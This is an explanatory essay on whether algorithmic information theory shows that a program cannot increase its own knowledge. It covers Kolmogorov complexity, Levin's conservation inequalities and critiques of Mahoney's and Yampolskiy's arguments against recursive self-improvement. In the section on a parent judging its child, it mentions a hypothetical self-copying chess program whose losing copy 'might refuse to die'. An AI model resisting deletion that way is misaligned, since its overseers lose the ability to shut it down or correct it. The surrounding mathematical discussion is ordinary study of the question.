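# Can algorithmic information theory define knowledge, and does it show that a program cannot increase its own?

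## What is being claimed, and which concepts does the claim rest on?

Algorithmic information theory is a branch of mathematics and computer science that measures the information in a single object, such as a text or a table of numbers, by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed it independently in the 1960s. It complements Claude Shannon's 1948 theory, which measures how many bits a sender needs on average to transmit messages from a source with known probabilities. Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that Shannon's measure has trouble with a question like "what is the information in this book", because nobody has a believable probability distribution over possible books. Kolmogorov's measure depends only on the book itself, so it doesn't need such a distribution.

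Some writers take theorems that limit how far computation can raise algorithmic information to show that a program cannot increase its own knowledge. They argue, roughly, that a program's code and input determine what it does, so they already imply everything it will ever compute, and running the program adds no knowledge. If that is right, a program that rewrites itself a thousand times gains no knowledge by doing so, and new knowledge can only come from outside.

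Mahoney gave an early version of the claim in *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), a mailing-list post about recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself, including its ability to improve. Mahoney wrote that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, "cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity". In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015), Yampolskiy took a later proof of Mahoney's to imply a "very limited amount of knowledge gain" for such systems. Hector Zenil's *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related case about models that learn from their own output with no lasting signal from outside.

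### Three things the claim could mean

"No more knowledge" is ambiguous, and much of the dispute comes from switching between its meanings. It could mean that the program gains no information content, so the shortest description of its memory is no longer after the run than before. It could mean that the program gains no information about the world, so one could learn no more about tomorrow's weather from its memory after the run than before. Or it could mean that the program gains no ability, so it never gets better at playing, predicting or proving anything.

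A commenter on *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference between these senses with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. The commenter compares the program after one game of self-play with the same program after 10<sup>20</sup> games. The source code is identical except for the few characters that state the number of games, so the two have almost the same shortest description, and therefore almost the same information content. But only the second can play Go well right now. AlphaZero's training also draws random numbers, but the comparison holds as long as a short formula generates them.

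The commenter's other case is a coin that someone flips and keeps hidden. Neither thinking harder nor building a more intelligent successor will reveal how it landed. Here the claim about the world looks simply true. The commenter accepts it but denies that people who talk about self-improvement ever assumed otherwise.

So the same claim is plausible for hidden coins but not for Go. We need the definitions to see which parts of it can be proved.

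### Information as program length

The theory measures all program lengths on one fixed universal machine, a computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on this machine and then halts. The machine must be able to detect where a program ends without an end-marker, which makes some programs slightly longer.

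Three strings of a million bits each show how the measure behaves.

The first string is a million zeros. A program to print it needs only a short loop and the number 1,000,000. For a string of n zeros, Grünwald and Vitányi give an upper bound of log n + 2 log log n bits plus a constant, with logarithms to base 2. The 2 log log n bits are needed to mark where the number ends. For a million zeros, the bound is about 20 + 9 = 29 bits, plus the fixed length of the loop. The true figure is probably lower, since a million is ten to the sixth power and so has a shorter description than most numbers of its size.

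The second string is the first million binary digits of π, which would pass most statistical tests for randomness. But a fixed program can print the first n digits for any n, so the bound is again 29 bits plus a constant. This constant is somewhat larger, because calculating π takes more code than printing zeros.

The third string records a million flips of a fair coin. There are fewer than 2<sup>m</sup> binary strings shorter than m bits, so there are fewer than 2<sup>m</sup> programs that short, and each prints at most one string. Fewer than one in 2<sup>20</sup> of all million-bit strings, about one in a million, can therefore be printed by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself. A program can also print any string by quoting it in full, so the complexity of the coin flips is almost certainly very close to a million bits. A biased coin gives a string of intermediate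 complexity. If it lands heads nine times in ten, a million flips have a complexity of roughly 469,000 bits.

This ranking is a problem for anyone who wants to equate K with knowledge. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his online notebook entry *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015), writes that K is a poor measure of complexity because it is "maximal for totally random things". A million coin flips teach nobody anything, yet their K is thousands of times higher than that of the digits of π.

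A program that can read y as input may need fewer bits to produce x. The conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the smallest number of bits that such a program can have. Let x be the record of coin flips and let y be the same record with heads and tails swapped. K(x) is about a million bits, but K(x|y) is only the few bits needed to encode the instruction to swap them back. If y is an unrelated record, it doesn't shorten the program, so K(x|y) stays near a million.

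The algorithmic mutual information I(x:y) counts the bits that two objects share:

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), up to small terms,

where K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both. Suppose y repeats the first half of the coin-flip record and then continues with 500,000 fresh flips. Each string alone has a complexity of about 1,000,000 bits. Together they need only about 1,500,000, because the common half has to appear just once. The mutual information is the difference, 500,000 bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define the quantity a little differently, as the saving in describing x that comes from having the shortest program for y. The two versions agree up to a constant, by a theorem of Péter Gács with a difficult proof, and the agreement makes the measure symmetric: y carries as much information about x as x does about y. Putting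 y itself in place of its shortest program introduces an error of logarithmic size, some tens of bits for strings of this length.

These definitions make two senses of the claim precise. A program's information content is K of its memory, and its information about the world is I between that memory and a description of the relevant part of the world. Neither K nor I measures ability, since neither depends on how well the program plays Go or how long it takes to choose a move.

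### What depends on the machine, and what nobody can calculate

Switching from one universal machine to another changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, however long x is. Without this limit, K would be of little use. The limit exists because any universal machine can imitate any other. Suppose the two machines are the programming languages LISP and Java. Someone can write a compiler in LISP that runs Java programs. Putting this compiler in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x, so the LISP complexity of x exceeds its Java complexity by at most the length of the compiler. The same argument works in the other direction. The fixed number of bits is called the additive constant and is usually written O(1).

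The constant can be large, though. A machine could have a single instruction that prints one particular record of a million coin flips. On that machine the record has a complexity of a few bits, and the constant that separates the machine from an ordinary one is about a million bits. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore call the theory inherently asymptotic and say that stating the exact complexity of a particular string is not very meaningful. Likewise, a theorem that forbids growth "beyond an additive constant" is informative only when the amounts involved are much larger than the constant.

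A worse difficulty is that no program can calculate K. If some program could, one could write a second program that goes through all strings in order, shortest first, works out the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is at least a million bits. (Such a string must exist, since there are only finitely many programs below that length.) If the routine for K and the search loop take 10,000 bits between them, and stating the number 1,000,000 takes about 40 more by a generous estimate, the second program is some 10,040 bits long. But it prints a string that has no program shorter than a million bits. That is a contradiction, so the routine for K cannot exist. A bigger routine would not help, because one can always raise the target, and the number of bits needed to state it grows far more slowly than the target itself.

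One can approach K from above by running all the short programs side by side and noting the shortest that has printed x so far. This record falls towards the true value, but some shorter programs will still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether one of them will eventually print x. Ordinary compression software also gives an upper bound. Grünwald and Vitányi think that for many compressors this bound is close to K for most strings of interest, while Shalizi insists that one cannot approximate K with the compressor gzip. He is plainly right about the digits of π, which a short program can print, because gzip searches for repeated passages, finds none it can use and leaves the file near its full length.

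Nobody can therefore test the claim by measuring a program's complexity before and after a run, so support for it has to come from proof.

### Closed programs and open ones

The claim is strongest for a closed program, meaning one that receives no input and no random bits after it starts. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky states the content version for this case, with an explicit exception for systems that have a source of true randomness, but disputes that it limits what a closed program can do. His example is a simulated evolution that puts 10<sup>44</sup> artificial organisms through a competition and prints the winner. However intricate the winner is, it has a complete description no longer than the program that specifies the tournament and picks out the best competitor.

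Yudkowsky writes that a closed system can never increase in Kolmogorov complexity, which is slightly too strong. McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, quotes Peter de Blanc's counterexample of a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number in each copy. The machine has infinitely many different descendants, but only finitely many programs exist below any given length, so some descendants must be more complex than the original. The increase is tiny, about the number of bits needed to write the model number.

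By contrast, an open program can gain content, and what it gains depends on its input. A program that reads a thermometer a million times gains content about the weather. One that records a million flips from a hardware random-number generator increases its K just as readily, but it only gains information about those flips. A program that reads other people's text receives their observations and the results of their thinking, some of which it might have worked out itself with a lot of computation.

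Mahoney wanted to exclude all such sources. Denis (2008), in *Re: A model of RSI*, reproduces a message in which Mahoney stipulates that recursive self-improvement makes no use of "external information not available at the start", so he does not count machine learning, human education or evolution as examples of it. A limit on self-improvement in his sense therefore does not apply to most of what people ordinarily call learning. A "closed" program need not be ignorant, however. It can start its run with an entire library in memory, never receive another bit, and still have centuries of work ahead of it in working out what the library implies.

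### A table of primes

The definitions alone do not settle whether the claim is true, as a small example shows. A program of a few lines can test each whole number for divisors and print the primes, stopping at the millionth, which is 15,485,863. The person who wrote it need not have known that number, or more than a handful of the other primes it prints.

Measured by K, the table contains almost nothing beyond the program, since describing it takes only a constant for the code and at most about 30 bits for the instruction to stop after a million entries. Yet someone who wants to know the millionth prime can find it at the bottom of the table and cannot find it by reading the code. A defender of the claim will answer that the run added no knowledge, because the author already had everything required and only had to wait. The obvious reply is that having a method for finding something out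 is different from having found it out, and that people pay for mathematicians and computers to get from one to the other.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) presents the same conflict as a seeming paradox of information theory, in which deterministic transformations of data cannot increase information yet appear to produce something new and useful. It attributes the paradox partly to the assumption, shared by Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures, that the observer has unlimited computing power. The code and the table are equally good to such an observer.

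Defending the claim therefore requires a theorem and a definition of knowledge. The theorem must state exactly what quantity a program cannot increase, for which programs, and up to what constant. There are several candidates, including an inequality that *Algorithmic information theory* (Hutter, 2007) lists as "information non-increase". Under the definition, knowing more must mean having more of that quantity.

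## What can a program provably not increase?

The simplest candidate is Kolmogorov complexity itself. If a program computes a function f and halts on the input x, then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + O(1),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. The output is never much more complex than the input and the program taken together.

### The proof for programs that halt

The proof is to build a program that prints f(x) and count its bits. The program consists of a fixed control routine followed by the shortest program for x, which has K(x) bits, and the shortest program for f, which has K(f) bits. The control routine runs the program for x, passes the result to the program for f and prints the output. The universal machine detects where each program stops, so it needs no separators. The whole program therefore has K(x) + K(f) bits plus the length of the control routine, and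 the shortest program for f(x) can't be longer than that. The control routine is the same for every x and f, so its length is the additive constant.

For example, the record of a million coin flips can be read as a binary number, and f can be the function that squares it. The square is about two million bits long, but its complexity is still about a million bits, plus the length of a squaring routine, perhaps a few hundred bits. Its complexity also can't be much below a million bits, because a square-root routine recovers the original number, and the same theorem applied to that routine gives the bound in the other direction. The computer scientist Leonid Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first published in 1984, calls K "approximately invariant" because no computable function can raise it by more than a constant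 that depends on the function. Functions that discard information can lower it by any amount.

A closed program takes no input x. If it halts, it is itself a program for its output, and K is the length of the shortest such program. The output's complexity is therefore at most the program's own length, plus an additive constant if the program runs on a different machine from the one used to define K. A 10,000-bit program may print a million pages, but together those pages have a complexity of at most a little more than 10,000 bits.

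### Growth during a run

This theorem applies to the evolution tournament in *Complexity and Intelligence*, because the tournament stops after a fixed number of generations and prints the winner. It doesn't imply the essay's general claim that no closed system can ever increase in complexity. The theorem covers only final output, and most of what a system holds in memory as it runs is not its final output.

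Call the contents of memory after t steps s<sub>t</sub>. Anyone who has the program and the number t can reconstruct s<sub>t</sub> by running the program for t steps and then reading its memory. That gives

K(s<sub>t</sub>) ≤ K(program) + K(t) + O(1).

Complexity can grow during a run, but at most about as fast as the logarithm of the running time t, because K(t) is at most log t + 2 log log t bits plus a constant.

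The K(t) term is unnecessary for the final output of a program that halts, because the program determines its own stopping time. But the program may pass through states far more complex than that output. For example, a short program can count from zero to 2<sup>1000</sup>, print that number and stop. The final number is simple, since "two to the power of a thousand" describes it completely. But most of the numbers before it have about a thousand binary digits and no pattern, so their complexity is close to a thousand bits. The complexity of the program's memory therefore rises to nearly a thousand bits during the run and falls to almost nothing by the end.

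Peter de Blanc's self-copying machine of 2008 uses this kind of growth as a counterexample. Each copy has a model number one higher than its parent's, and some descendant must be more complex than machine 1. In the argument as McCabe quotes it, K is the complexity of machine 1, and machine N is the first whose complexity exceeds K. Its parent, machine N − 1, has a complexity of at most K, so it has built a machine more complex than itself.

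This refutes Mahoney's claim that a machine cannot output a more complex one, but not the theorem. The function "copy the machine and add one to its number" has a fixed complexity, and the theorem allows each child to exceed its parent by that amount plus a constant. These allowances don't add up over generations, because machine n can be described by giving only machine 1 and the number n. So n generations add at most K(n) bits plus a constant. That is about 29 bits for a million generations, and about 17 for a program that rewrites itself a thousand times by a fixed rule.

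The growth is real, though, because anyone who has machine n can read n off it, and most numbers have no description much shorter than their own digits. It is also uneven, since machine number 2<sup>100</sup> is simpler than nearly all of the machines shortly before it.

In practice, the bound allows little growth. Suppose a closed program runs at 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second for 10<sup>10</sup> years, somewhat less than the age of the universe. That is about 3.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds, so the program takes about 3.2 × 10<sup>35</sup> steps, or roughly 2<sup>118</sup>. The logarithm of the running time is 118, and 2 log log t adds another 14. The program's memory can therefore end up at most about 130 bits, plus the constant, more complex than the program. That is about the size of a sixteen-character password in ordinary text encoding. Doubling the running time adds about one more bit,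 and gaining a million bits this way would take something like 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> steps. Mahoney later used this logarithm to derive a limit on self-improving programs.

In one case the growth looks much larger. *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (Vereshchagin, 2019) describes a procedure that takes a number n, runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel, and adds each program's output to a list when it halts. Once the last program that will ever halt has done so, the list contains every string with a complexity of n bits or less. The finished list must have a complexity of at least about n, because one could easily use it to find a string that is not on it. For n = 1000, the procedure starts from a number that takes about 17 bits to describe and ends with a list whose complexity is at least about 1000 bits.

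The procedure never halts, because some of the programs it runs never halt, so the theorem about final outputs doesn't apply to it. The logarithmic bound does apply, and it implies that the list can't be complete before about 2<sup>960</sup> steps, ignoring constants. The procedure also doesn't indicate when the list is complete. Someone using it would have to know when to stop waiting, and that knowledge alone amounts to nearly a thousand bits.

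### Information about something else

These bounds concern the total complexity of a program's memory, whatever it is about. The theorem that matters more for knowledge of the world concerns the mutual information between the memory and some fixed string y, which could be a weather record or the contents of a sealed envelope. Processing x cannot substantially raise it:

I(f(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + K(f) + O(1).

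Levin's *Laws of Information Conservation (Nongrowth)* (1974) introduced results of this type, and his 1984 paper summarizes the idea: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!"

Intuitively, if f(x) helps to describe y, then x helps just as much, because anyone with x can compute f(x). The proof is less obvious because I(x:y) measures the saving for someone who has x′, the shortest program for x, and not just x itself. The saving from z = f(x) likewise assumes that one has z′, the shortest program for z. One can compute z from x′, but no general procedure computes z′ from z.

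Grünwald and Vitányi close this gap with a short calculation. It needs the addition rule K(x,z) = K(x) + K(z|x′), a hard theorem of Gács that underlies the symmetry of mutual information. This rule and all the lines below hold up to a constant.

1. One way to describe x, y and z together is to describe z first and then obtain x and y separately from z′. So K(x,y,z) ≤ K(z) + K(x|z′) + K(y|z′).
2. By the addition rule, K(z) + K(x|z′) equals K(x,z), which in turn equals K(x) + K(z|x′). So K(x,y,z) ≤ K(x) + K(z|x′) + K(y|z′).
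3. The addition rule also gives K(x,y,z) = K(x) + K(y,z|x′), and describing y and z takes at least as many bits as describing y alone. So K(x) + K(y|x′) ≤ K(x,y,z).
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together and cancelling K(x) leaves K(y|x′) ≤ K(z|x′) + K(y|z′).

Since I(x:y) = K(y) − K(y|x′) and I(z:y) = K(y) − K(y|z′), the gain from processing is K(y|x′) − K(y|z′). By step 4, this is at most K(z|x′), the number of bits needed to compute z from x′. A program for f is enough to compute z from x′, up to a constant number of extra bits, so the gain is at most K(f) plus a constant.

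In the earlier example, x and y are records of a million coin flips each and share 500,000 bits. Deleting the half of x that is not in y lowers the complexity of x to 500,000 bits but leaves its mutual information with y unchanged. Deleting the shared half instead lowers the mutual information to about zero. A program that raised the mutual information to 600,000 bits would have to be at least about 100,000 bits long, because it would have to contain the missing flips.

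The K(f) term is needed because a program can ignore its input and print an encyclopaedia that its author typed into the code. For a program that rewrites itself, we should therefore count all of its code and stored data as x. Then f is just "run the machine for t steps", so the logarithmic allowance applies again, and after t steps the memory shares at most about log t more bits with y than the program did at the start.

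Even this allowance is mostly an illusion. A counter that runs long enough will pass through every possible 64-bit password, and at one moment its memory will share all 64 bits with a particular account's password. But it also passes through all the wrong passwords, and whoever stops it at the right one must already know that password.

### Adding coin flips

None of this covers a program that can toss coins. A closed program can't print a string whose plain complexity is much greater than its own, but a program with a supply of random bits can do so by copying them out. Levin (2013), in *Forbidden Information*, uses this contrast to warn against reading too much into proofs that no algorithm can do something. His example is that rolling dice can produce arbitrarily long strings that can't be compressed to half their length, though no algorithm can.

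For information about a fixed y, coins make almost no difference. Suppose a program has x in memory and draws a random string z, with probabilities that some algorithm can compute from x. In Vereshchagin's statement of Levin's result, the average of 2<sup>I((x,z):y)</sup> over all the draws is at most

2<sup>I(x:y) + c</sup>,

where c depends on the algorithm for the probabilities but not on x or y. A quantity that is never negative can exceed 2<sup>k</sup> times its average in at most one case out of 2<sup>k</sup>. (This is Markov's inequality, from elementary probability theory.) So the probability that x and z together share at least I(x:y) + c + k bits with y is at most 2<sup>−k</sup>. A gain of 20 bits beyond the constant has a chance of less than one in a million, and a gain of 100 bits will never happen.

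The result depends on the exact definition of mutual information. It holds for I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), with K measured by programs whose end the machine can detect, and the only error term is the constant c. Levin's 1984 paper gives the same bound in units based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits each, and Vereshchagin restates it in bits. Kolmogorov's original 1965 definition was K(x) − K(x|y), with y itself as the condition instead of its shortest program. Levin notes that the conservation inequalities are false for this older definition, even when the processing is just cutting off half of x. The two definitions differ by an amount of the order of log K(x,y), which for strings of a million bits means some multiple of 20 bits. That difference is small relative to a million bits, but a statement about the odds of gaining 30 bits by luck would be worthless if the measure itself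 could vary by 40.

For draws whose probabilities don't depend on x, such as coin flips, Levin's proof takes only a few lines. Write m(x) for 2<sup>−K(x)</sup>, so that 2<sup>I(x:y)</sup> becomes the fraction m(x,y) / (m(x) m(y)). What has to be shown is that the sum over all z of P(z) m(x,y,z) / m(x,z) is at most a constant times m(x,y) / m(x). Three facts are enough:

- P(z) is at most a constant times m(z). A code that gives the likelier strings shorter code words describes z in about −log P(z) bits, so K(z) can't be much larger than that.
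- m(x) m(z) is at most a constant times m(x,z), because a program for x followed by a program for z is a program for the pair.
- The sum of m(x,y,z) over all z is at most a constant times m(x,y). If many short programs print triples that begin with x and y, then the pair x, y must have a short program too.

The first two facts imply that P(z) / m(x,z) is at most a constant divided by m(x), and the third bounds the sum.

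Random flips agree with any record of flips in half of all places on average, but this agreement gives no information about the record. If y and z are each a million random flips, they will match in about 500,000 positions, but specifying where they match takes as many bits as the matches save. If they matched in 60 percent of positions, z would shorten the description of y by about 29,000 bits, because the list of matching positions could then be compressed somewhat. The chance of reaching 60 percent agreement by luck is about 2<sup>−29,000</sup>, as the theorem requires.

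Drawing many times and keeping the luckiest result doesn't help either, because selecting that result is itself a computation. If the program selects it using what it has in memory, the theorem covers the draws and the selection together, and the limit on the gain stays the same. If a login screen selects it by rejecting wrong passwords, the program is no longer closed, because each rejection is input about the password.

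Levin uses conservation to close a loophole in Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that no program can list axioms that consistently settle every statement of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. This leaves open whether such axioms could be found by other means, since the theory can be completed in many ways and random choice sometimes succeeds where algorithms fail. Levin describes an artificial theory for which no program can list a completion, but choosing one axiom at random from each of a series of pairs gives one with a probability of 99 percent. He proves that random choice can't work for Peano arithmetic. Any completion that settles all the n-bit cases shares nearly n bits of information with one particular sequence, so a randomised algorithm finds one with a probability of only about 2<sup>−n</sup>, up to a factor that grows far more slowly.

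He also proposes that no physical process can produce significant information about such a sequence, which he calls the Independence Postulate. He acknowledges that the theorems cover only algorithms, random draws and combinations of the two, and that he is assuming everything in nature is built from these. He compares this assumption to the impossibility of generating power from uniform heat. If the postulate holds, I(x:y) is limited for any real system and any mathematically defined y.

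### The data-processing inequality

Shannon's theory has its own version of non-growth, the data-processing inequality. It is about random variables, meaning quantities that take their values with given probabilities. If X and Y are random variables and T is any function, then

I(X;T(Y)) ≤ I(X;Y),

where I(X;Y), with a semicolon, stands for the average number of bits that knowing Y saves in describing X.

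The proof is much easier than in the algorithmic case. Someone who has Y learns nothing more about X from T(Y), so Y and T(Y) together carry exactly I(X;Y) bits about X. T(Y) alone can't carry more than the two together, so I(X;T(Y)) ≤ I(X;Y). *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives the inequality for a Markov chain, a sequence of random variables in which each depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. This form also covers processing with added noise, provided the noise is independent of X given Y.

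Let X be a coin toss and Y the report of a witness who is right nine times out of ten. Y carries 0.53 bits of information about X, and processing Y cannot increase that amount. A second witness who makes independent mistakes would add information, because their report is new data.

The inequality holds exactly, with no additive constant, even when T is not computable. It therefore settles the case of the hidden coin from the beginning of the discussion, which the algorithmic theorem can't do because its O(1) term may be larger than a single bit. By Shannon's measure, a mind with no evidence about the toss has zero bits of information about it, and will still have exactly zero however long it thinks.

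The inequality applies only to random variables. A particular closed program with a particular memory is not random, so its Shannon information about anything is zero both before and after the run, even if its memory contains an encyclopaedia. For a single program we need the algorithmic version, which holds only up to constants. Grünwald and Vitányi show that the two measures agree on average to within a bound: if x and y are drawn from a distribution that a k-bit program computes, the average of I(x:y) is within about 2k bits of Shannon's value.

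### Running time, usefulness and truth

All of these theorems ignore how long a computation takes. Levin mentions in passing in his 1984 paper that speed is "as a rule, ignored in this work". The logarithmic bound shows how much this leaves out. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram considers cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change step by step according to a fixed rule. To specify the state after t steps, it is enough to give t, which has only log t binary digits. But for some rules there may be no quicker way to find that state than to run all t steps. In the example of the fast computer, 130 extra bits are enough to describe the result of ten billion years of work, and K counts only the bits. Later work on accessible information tries to count both the bits and the time.

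These measures also leave out usefulness. Grünwald and Vitányi acknowledge that complexity and mutual information do not distinguish meaningful information from meaningless information, and Levin remarks that Kolmogorov information is "not the only desirable commodity". McCabe notes that a billion PCs probably have a complexity within a few orders of magnitude of that of a single PC, but nobody would conclude that they can do only slightly more. Conversely, *Complexity and Intelligence* points out that a mind that takes in random bits becomes more complex but no better at mathematics. A bound on K therefore does not establish a bound on anything people want from a program without a further argument connecting the two.

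The theorems also do not distinguish truth from falsehood. Putting "It is false that" in front of every sentence in an accurate encyclopaedia makes every sentence false, but a short program can remove the words, so the two versions share the same number of bits with any description of the world, up to a constant. A program that held the false version and switched to the accurate one would correct every error, while its information about the world stayed the same, give or take the length of that short program.

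## How was the theorem turned into a limit on self-improving AI?

The non-growth theorems are about bits, while the claim about self-improving AI is about ability. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with at least these steps:

1. A program cannot raise its own information content.
2. Knowledge is information content.
3. Greater ability requires more knowledge.
4. Therefore a program cannot make itself more able.

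None of the writers discussed here sets out the whole argument. Mahoney stated the first premise in June 2008 and offered it as a reason to doubt recursive self-improvement, leaving out both premises about knowledge. Yampolskiy supplied the second premise in passing in 2015, by treating a bound on complexity as a bound on knowledge. The Twitter user @atroyn left out knowledge, defined intelligence as prediction, and argued that a more intelligent program must be more complex.

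The first premise is false as it stands, because a program's complexity can grow by about the logarithm of its running time. A defender can repair it by saying that information content cannot grow by more than a few bits. But the conclusion then needs another premise, that a few extra bits can add only a little ability, and none of them states it.

### Mahoney's model

In September 2008 Mahoney announced a draft paper with a formal definition of recursive self-improvement, together with a working program that he called "rather trivial". Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports the definitions:

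- A goal is a function G that gives every whole number a score. P(t) is the number that program P prints when it gets the input t and runs for t steps, or 0 if it hasn't halted by then. P has the goal G if more time never lowers its score and always raises it eventually.
- Q improves on P if both have the goal G and Q at some point scores higher than P without falling behind later. (As Yampolskiy prints it, the last condition contradicts the one before it, so this is a reconstruction of what Mahoney presumably meant.)
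- An improving sequence is an endless series of programs P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub>, P<sub>3</sub> and so on, each of which improves on the one before.
- P<sub>1</sub> is a recursively self-improving program if it starts such a series by itself. The input −1 serves as a request for a successor, so P<sub>1</sub> prints P<sub>2</sub> when it receives −1, P<sub>2</sub> prints P<sub>3</sub>, and so on.

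A program that meets these conditions is easy to write. Let the score be the printed number itself. *Artificial Superintelligence* (Reddy, 2020), a preprint that restates the definitions, calls this the identity goal. The program P<sub>i</sub> stores the number i and prints t × 2<sup>i</sup> when it receives t. When it receives −1, it prints a copy of itself with i increased by one. Given enough time to finish, each program scores twice as much as the program that printed it, so P<sub>1</sub> is a recursively self-improving program.

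Mahoney's bound applies to all such programs. As with de Blanc's numbered copies, the complexity of P<sub>n</sub> exceeds that of P<sub>1</sub> by at most about log n. Yampolskiy gives the result as "not greater than O(log n)", which leaves out the size of P<sub>1</sub>. That size doesn't depend on n, but it could be billions of bits. The bound therefore limits only how much the programs grow from P<sub>1</sub>.

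It also places no limit on the score. In the example, a thousand generations multiply the score by 2<sup>1000</sup> and add at most about 17 bits of complexity, plus a constant. Mahoney's own definitions therefore allow a program to improve forever by its own standard while its complexity hardly changes, which is a problem for using the bound as a limit on self-improvement.

Printing bigger numbers isn't intelligence, but Mahoney's definitions don't exclude it, and he soon conceded a closely related point. In the thread *A model of RSI*, Denis objected that there is no real difference between a program and its data, so a program that "rewrites itself" is an illusion. His example was a recursive program for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The program keeps a changing list of the moves still to be made. Someone who watches only this list could think the program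 keeps rewriting itself, though the code that produces the list never changes. Mahoney agreed that under his definitions a self-rewriting program was no different from a simple program whose output improves when it gets more time. After all, a single program can generate P<sub>2</sub>, P<sub>3</sub> and the rest internally, run the last of them and print its answer.

Mahoney then tried to settle which cases counted by excluding those that use outside information. A further reason he gave for leaving out cases like human education was that the agents in them have different goals from the whole system, as a teacher's goals differ from a student's. The examples he accepted included computer-aided software engineering, books on how to write books, and "accumulating knowledge on how to better accumulate and use knowledge". The last example is hard to reconcile with the argument that others later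 built on his bound. If such a system uses no outside information and still accumulates knowledge, then knowledge can't be the same as information content.

### Whether a parent can judge its child

Mahoney's June list contained another argument against recursive self-improvement, which does not depend on complexity. If an agent could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent, he wrote, "it would already be that smart". In a message five days later, he looked for counterexamples to the claim about testing. The parent alone had to decide which of its children were fitter, and he suggested using tests that are hard to solve but easy to check. An agent could factor the product of two random thousand-digit primes, prove theorems that a machine can check, or look for a shorter program that prints a particular snapshot of Wikipedia. It could also make a randomly changed copy of itself and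 play chess against it, and the loser would die.

He found flaws in each of these. The copy might refuse to die after losing. The players might eventually solve chess completely, and then they would stop improving. Factoring has no such end, since the numbers can always get longer, but people believe it is hard only because many have tried and failed. He concluded that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

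That conclusion doesn't follow from the example. Anyone who can find two large primes and multiply them can set a factoring problem that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time, and can check a proposed answer by multiplication. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but a test can show which of two programs factors faster without such a proof. So for at least some abilities, an agent can recognise a better agent without being as good itself.

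This isn't so for many abilities. Mahoney mentions winning an election and making a blockbuster film. A large part of the public judges both, and a closed program can't consult the public.

### From complexity to knowledge

The definitions that Yampolskiy reports don't mention knowledge, and he doesn't argue for treating Mahoney's bound on complexity as a bound on knowledge. He suggests that if intelligence is a computational resource, a system can't produce extra intelligence, just as a perpetual-motion machine can't produce extra energy. He presents Mahoney's claim about Turing machines as a similar point.

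The analogy to conservation of energy is weaker than it looks, because that law doesn't stop an engineer from building an engine that does more work with the same fuel. Likewise, a program that rewrites its search routine to run ten times faster gets more done on the same computer, and in his own paper Yampolskiy counts "solving same problems faster" as a form of improvement.

McCabe had already answered the complexity claim in 2008 with the example of a billion PCs. If the machines are identical, the only extra complexity comes from stating how many there are, which takes at most about 40 bits plus a constant. The example refutes the idea that more ability always requires more information. It is less effective against Yampolskiy, who says that simply adding hardware doesn't count as recursive self-improvement, because the system gets no better at improving itself. To qualify, the system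 would have to design a faster kind of memory instead of buying more of the old kind. But it could also work out that design from what it already had, and then its complexity would hardly change either.

McCabe added that the question is moot because the input to any real device is enormously complex. This rebuts the practical argument but leaves open Mahoney's question about what a system could do without such input.

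### Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy also offers a proof that doesn't use Kolmogorov complexity. Let R<sub>1</sub> be a program that cannot solve a problem X. Suppose it modifies its source code and can then solve X. R<sub>1</sub> made this modification itself, so it could count as part of R<sub>1</sub>'s way of solving X. Then R<sub>1</sub> was able to solve X after all, which contradicts the assumption. He concludes that R<sub>1</sub> can't make any modification that would allow it to solve X.

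The proof uses "cannot solve X" in two senses. Normally it means that R<sub>1</sub>, run as it stands, fails to find a solution, say within an hour. But when the proof counts the rewriting as part of the solution, "cannot solve X" must mean that nothing R<sub>1</sub> ever does, including building other programs, will lead to a solution.

In the ordinary sense there is no contradiction, because R<sub>1</sub> can fail at X today, spend a month rewriting itself, and then solve X in an hour. In the wider sense the proof is valid but empty, because it assumes that R<sub>1</sub> will never build a program that solves X and then concludes the same thing. The same reasoning would show that nobody can learn to juggle by practising alone, because anyone who learned that way would count as having been able to juggle before they started.

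A small formal model shows the difference between present and later ability. Wenyi Wang's *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (2018) defines a class of self-improving systems and gives efficient, computable examples for a restricted version. In the version that Reddy works through, there are four programs, and each writes one of the four at random with fixed probabilities. Program 1 is the best. Program 3 writes each of the four equally often, so it would need four attempts on average to write program 1 itself. Program 2 writes program 1 three times out of four. If the system switches to program 2 whenever program 3 happens to write it, the average number of attempts starting from program 3 falls to 8/3, or about 2.7. Program 3's chance of writing program 1 directly is the same in both cases, so the whole gain comes from switching to program 2.

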